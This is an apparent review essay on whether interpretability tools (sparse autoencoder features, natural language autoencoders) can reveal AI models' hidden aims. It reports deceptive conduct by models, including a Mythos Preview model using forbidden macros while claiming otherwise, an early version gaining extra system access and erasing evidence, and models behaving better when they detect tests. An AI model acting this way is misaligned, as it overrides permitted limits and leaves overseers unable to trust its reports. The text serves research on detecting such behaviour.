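Suppose a feature labelled "deception" fires while a model is writing to a customer. Even if the label is accurate, at least three explanations are possible:

- The text is about deception, for example because the customer asked for advice on avoiding scams.
- The model represents the customer, or someone else in the conversation, as dishonest.
- The model is itself deceiving the customer.

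Only cases where the model itself deceives someone bear directly on its aims, and they are probably rarer than cases where the text is about deception or the model suspects another party. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 100,000 conversations. In 5,000 of them the text is about deception, in 1,000 the model suspects another party, and in 10 the model deceives someone. A feature that fires in 90% of each group would fire in 5,409 conversations, and the model would be deceiving someone in 9 of them, or about one in 600.

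Greater abstraction makes this worse, because a very abstract deception feature should fire in all three situations. A feature that fired in 90% of the model's own deceptions and only 1% of the other cases would flag about 69 cases, only 9 of them correctly. A narrower feature that also represents who is deceiving whom is therefore more useful for judging the model's aims.

A test to separate the readings needs cases in which the experimenter knows whether the model deceived. One could be built as follows:

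1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly when nothing depends on the answer.
2. Put the same questions in settings where a false answer helps the model complete its task, without mentioning lies, and keep the cases where it answers falsely.
3. Add comparison cases in which the model makes an honest mistake, accurately describes someone else's lie, or replies honestly to a lying user.
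4. Compare the feature's activation on the tokens of the model's own answers.
5. Suppress the feature and see whether the false answers become true while the model can still discuss lies.

A feature that fires on the model's own false answers but not in the comparison cases tracks the model's deception, while one that fires in all of them represents the topic. The last step is necessary because a feature could be active during a lie without helping to cause it.

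One example from Sonnet covers part of this test. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed it had, although a language model can't erase a word from the conversation it is reading. A feature for inner conflict was active just before this reply. When they set that feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and said it couldn't forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

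Sonnet therefore had the information it needed to reply honestly. But the experiment doesn't show that Sonnet meant to mislead, since "I've forgotten it" may be the usual polite answer to such a request. Raising a feature until the answer changes also doesn't show what caused the original answer. The case does show an advantage of dictionaries, because someone looking for dishonesty might not have thought to look for inner conflict.

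### A villain's character in GPT-4o

Templeton and colleagues asked whether features could reveal when extra training makes bad behaviour more likely. A year later, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a case in which they could, described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Earlier researchers had found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) on insecure code. Wang and colleagues got the same effect from bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

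They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using ordinary pretraining text. They then ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. Finally, they steered the model with each of these features to find the ten that most strongly controlled the malicious answers.

The strongest of the ten, called the toxic persona feature, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving it a role to play. Raising it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and lowering it reduced malicious answers in the fine-tuned models. The change in this one feature distinguished every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

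The feature's activation had also risen substantially when 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, though the models still scored 0% on the test for malicious answers. Misalignment appeared in that test only when at least 25% of the health-advice data or 75% of the code data was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the same test but had become more deceptive on other tests. This is the best evidence here that a feature can reveal a tendency before ordinary tests do.

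The finding doesn't fit any of the three readings exactly. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its pretraining text, and that training on bad answers strengthened the characters who would give them. On this account, the toxic persona feature represents the kind of character the model is playing. A character is closer to an aim than a topic is, but it doesn't specify what the model will do. For example, raising the feature led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, which few readers would take for a sign of malice.

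Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew that the models misbehaved, a grading model could easily detect the misbehaviour, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so a large change in the relevant features was to be expected. They also tried ranking features by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data alone, without the prompts that elicit malice. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor could have read those 100 labels, but without a known misbehaviour to steer against, could not have used steering to decide which of them mattered.

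### Features for being tested

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its behaviour during tests is poor evidence of its aims. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with that model, describes an attempt to measure this. Anthropic trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared the finished model with a version from early in post-training, the stage that shapes a model into an assistant.

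On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several of the features whose activations rose most concerned fake or fictional content. One fires on false statements and invented terms, and makes words such as "fake" and "suspicious" more likely. In one set of tests, Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's later remarks about being tested can't explain the rise. Activations hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents.

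A feature for fake content is also ambiguous. Many of these scenarios involve falsified records or concealed wrongdoing, so the feature could fire because the text describes fraud or because the model represents the whole scenario as artificial. Anthropic therefore suppressed ten such features one at a time, along with four directions found without an SAE by subtracting the activations on one prompt, such as "The following is a real scenario", from those on its opposite. The researchers then counted how often the model mentioned being tested and how often it misbehaved.

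| Test | Mentions being tested, unsteered | Misbehaves, unsteered | Misbehaves, most effective suppression | Older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In the first test, the model mentioned being tested less often when any of the fourteen directions was suppressed. Steering with ten random features at the same strength reduced these mentions less and led to no misbehaviour. So damage from steering doesn't by itself explain the results, and some of Sonnet 4.5's good conduct in this test seems to depend on representing the scenario as unreal. This would have been hard to show with behavioural tests alone. In one example, the model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test,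 but it deleted them when the researchers suppressed a direction for being tested.

But most suppressions produced little or no misbehaviour, and none made the finished model misbehave more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic can't rule out that some of the directions mix a representation of being tested with one of behaving ethically, in which case suppressing them would weaken both. The misbehaviour was also mostly compliance with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, rather than pursuit of the model's own goals.

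Features for deception or secrecy were not among those that changed notably, and Anthropic says this doesn't rule out strategic deception. The method ranks features by how much their average activation changed, so it would tend to miss a deception feature that was equally active at both stages or that fired on very few tokens. Absorption could also keep such a feature from firing on some text where it should, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* gives reasons to think it might fire less reliably in Russian or Serbian.

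The comparison showed one change related to sycophancy. The finished model flattered users less in behavioural tests, and its features for factual explanation became more active when users invited it to agree with them. Someone who monitored only a sycophantic-praise feature might have missed this change.

### A model with a hidden objective

The studies of GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 had no independent record of the model's aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created one by training a model to have a secret aim of exploiting errors in the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training.

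*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done for a version built on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers supplemented its training text with invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, and others were not, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

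Marks and colleagues then had four teams look for the objective without knowing what it was. Three teams found it, using methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to make the model reveal it. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. The three teams' success doesn't show that SAE features were enough, because those teams also had the training data.

Later experiments with AI agents as auditors strengthen this doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could find the objective with an SAE trained on the same text as the model, but failed with one whose training text lacked the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have served largely to search for incriminating text. A company auditing its own model doesn't know in advance which documents matter, and a dangerous aim might not come from any particular document.

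### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a different kind of autoencoder on the same model. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) represents an activation vector as a passage of English instead of a list of features. One language model, the verbaliser, writes a passage z from the vector h. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from the passage alone. Training minimises the average of

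‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Both models start as copies of the model under study and first learn from summaries of the text that produced each vector. These summaries allow them to explain about 30–40% of the variance, which further training raises to 60–80%. The loss doesn't require the passages to be true or even readable, so any honesty in them has to come from this starting point and from the usefulness of true descriptions for reconstruction.

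The researchers trained an NLA and an SAE for the model with the hidden objective, using general text without the invented documents. Agents with the NLA could find the objective without access to the training data. The SAE didn't reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the underlying idea that reward models favour them.

This is a notable success, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned from the invented documents. The activation may have only hinted at the Oxford study, with the verbaliser supplying the rest from its training. The result also depended on the layer. NLAs that read the model two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but not reward models.

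Anthropic has since used NLAs to examine new models before release. For Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the explanation of any of them mentioned being tested. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of these 10 the model's output never mentioned suspecting a test. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions, they flagged 2, both about designing evaluations. These percentages aren't probabilities that the model represents itself as being tested, because if one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, checking 50 would flag about 5% of responses. But the rates changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from representing a test.

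In another case from the same audit, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different answer. Explanations referred to deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported part of this account by showing that Opus had worked out 491 before it used the tool and relied more on that answer than on the tool's.

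Reports on two newer models describe more troubling cases. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a programming task, but it used one and added a variable declaring that it had not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead the task's grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) cites a case in which an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. The explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Anthropic also applied NLAs to Claude Opus 4.8 during its training and found cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned.

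In the two Mythos cases, the model's behavior was suspicious by itself, and the NLA added a motive. The Opus 4.8 cases matter more for detecting hidden aims, because the text gave no sign of what the model was reasoning about. But they also depend more on the NLA's explanations being accurate.

### How far to trust the explanations

NLA explanations often contain invented claims. One explanation of an activation from a text on Korean history named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more often true. They could check this only for claims about the text. Nobody can check claims about the model's motives in the same way, so a plausible motive might also be invented.

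Other researchers question whether the explanations describe the model's internal state at all. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual objection that a verbaliser might infer the nearby text and restate it instead of reporting anything else in the activation. If a transcript shows the model hiding evidence, such a verbaliser could write "trying to avoid detection" based on the text alone, as a human reader could. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) grants that the experiments on Opus 4.6 show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. That does not establish that the English passages describe the state correctly.

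*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment with a closely related method that shows the same gap. The method's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. An explanation can therefore identify an activation without describing what it represents.

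Bazzani and Mossing built a test with a known answer that resembles the problem of telling sycophancy from confusion. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 31 multiple-choice questions. A mark appeared beside the correct option in the first 30 and beside a wrong one in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and asked again. If the answer changed, the mark had influenced it. A language model then judged from the NLA's explanation alone whether the mark had influenced Qwen's answer.

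Scores on this test rose early in training and then stopped improving. None of the changes that Bazzani and Mossing made to the method helped, though most of their other tests improved. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about how the model would have behaved on a different prompt. They also cite a study in which several methods for reading activations, including NLAs, predicted how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour no better than reading the transcript did. If they are right, this seriously limits how well aims can be read from activations, because an aim shows up in what a model would do in other circumstances (its policy), and one activation may record only what the model is doing now.

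### Where simpler methods won

Before NLAs, researchers had tested whether SAE features help with practical tasks, with disappointing results. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on SAE features did worse than plain linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A plain probe can use the whole activation vector, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The team made SAE research a lower priority.

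*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 classification datasets, including under conditions where ready-made concepts should help most, such as few labelled examples or many wrong labels. SAE probes had no consistent advantage. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on two sizes of Gemma 2. Asking for a concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAE features were not competitive.

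These results matter most when the researcher already knows the concept and has examples of it. DeepMind's task also concerned what a user wanted rather than what the model wanted. For a model's own aims, labelled examples are scarce, and prompting is a poor test because a deceptive model could obey an instruction to sound honest. Templeton and colleagues found that directions built from only a few examples were impossible to interpret and mostly failed to steer Sonnet, even where features worked. But in Anthropic's later tests on Sonnet 4.5, directions from single pairs of prompts worked about as well as features. The SAE's advantage there was drawing attention to fake content as something worth testing.

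Since those negative results, researchers have mainly used features to suggest explanations and used other methods to test them. Wang and colleagues report that SAEs helped them progress faster than simpler methods did, and propose combining SAEs with those methods in an early-warning system. NLAs have now partly replaced SAEs for generating hypotheses, since they helped with the hidden objective when an SAE trained on the same text did not. Linear probes remain hard to beat for classifying activations by a known property.

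### Does reading aims get easier as models grow?

None of these studies compares models of different sizes under the same conditions. The comparisons within GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 vary training but not size, so the growth of the toxic persona feature and of the features for fake content is an effect of training. Nobody repeated Sonnet's search for treacherous-turn and sycophancy features on a smaller Claude model, so finding them in Sonnet doesn't show that size produced them.

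The closest thing to a comparison is in the paper that introduced NLAs, where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Opus 4.6. The NLA for Opus reconstructed activations less well than the other two throughout training but did best on four of five tests of whether explanations contained expected information. They warn against treating this as a comparison of model scale, because each NLA had its own training budget and settings. The tests also mostly covered information that a capable model could get by reading the prompt, so they don't measure how well an NLA reveals hidden aims.

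Capability can also make the evidence harder to interpret. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B often couldn't tell an essay writer's native language from the essay but did better when it read NLA explanations of its own activations. Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the essays alone, which left little for an NLA to add. The more capable model is arguably less opaque here because it can state more of what it represents, but only if it reports honestly, which is in doubt when the question is about its aims.

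A controlled test would give several sizes of one model family the same hidden objective, then have the same auditing agent investigate each with an SAE, with an NLA and with conversation alone. It would also need models of each size without the objective, to check that the agent doesn't report one in every large model. If the agent identified the models with the objective more often as size increased, without more false positives, that would be evidence that aims become easier to read. The hidden-objective experiments already provide a training method, a scoring rule and an auditing agent for such a test, but only for one size of model.
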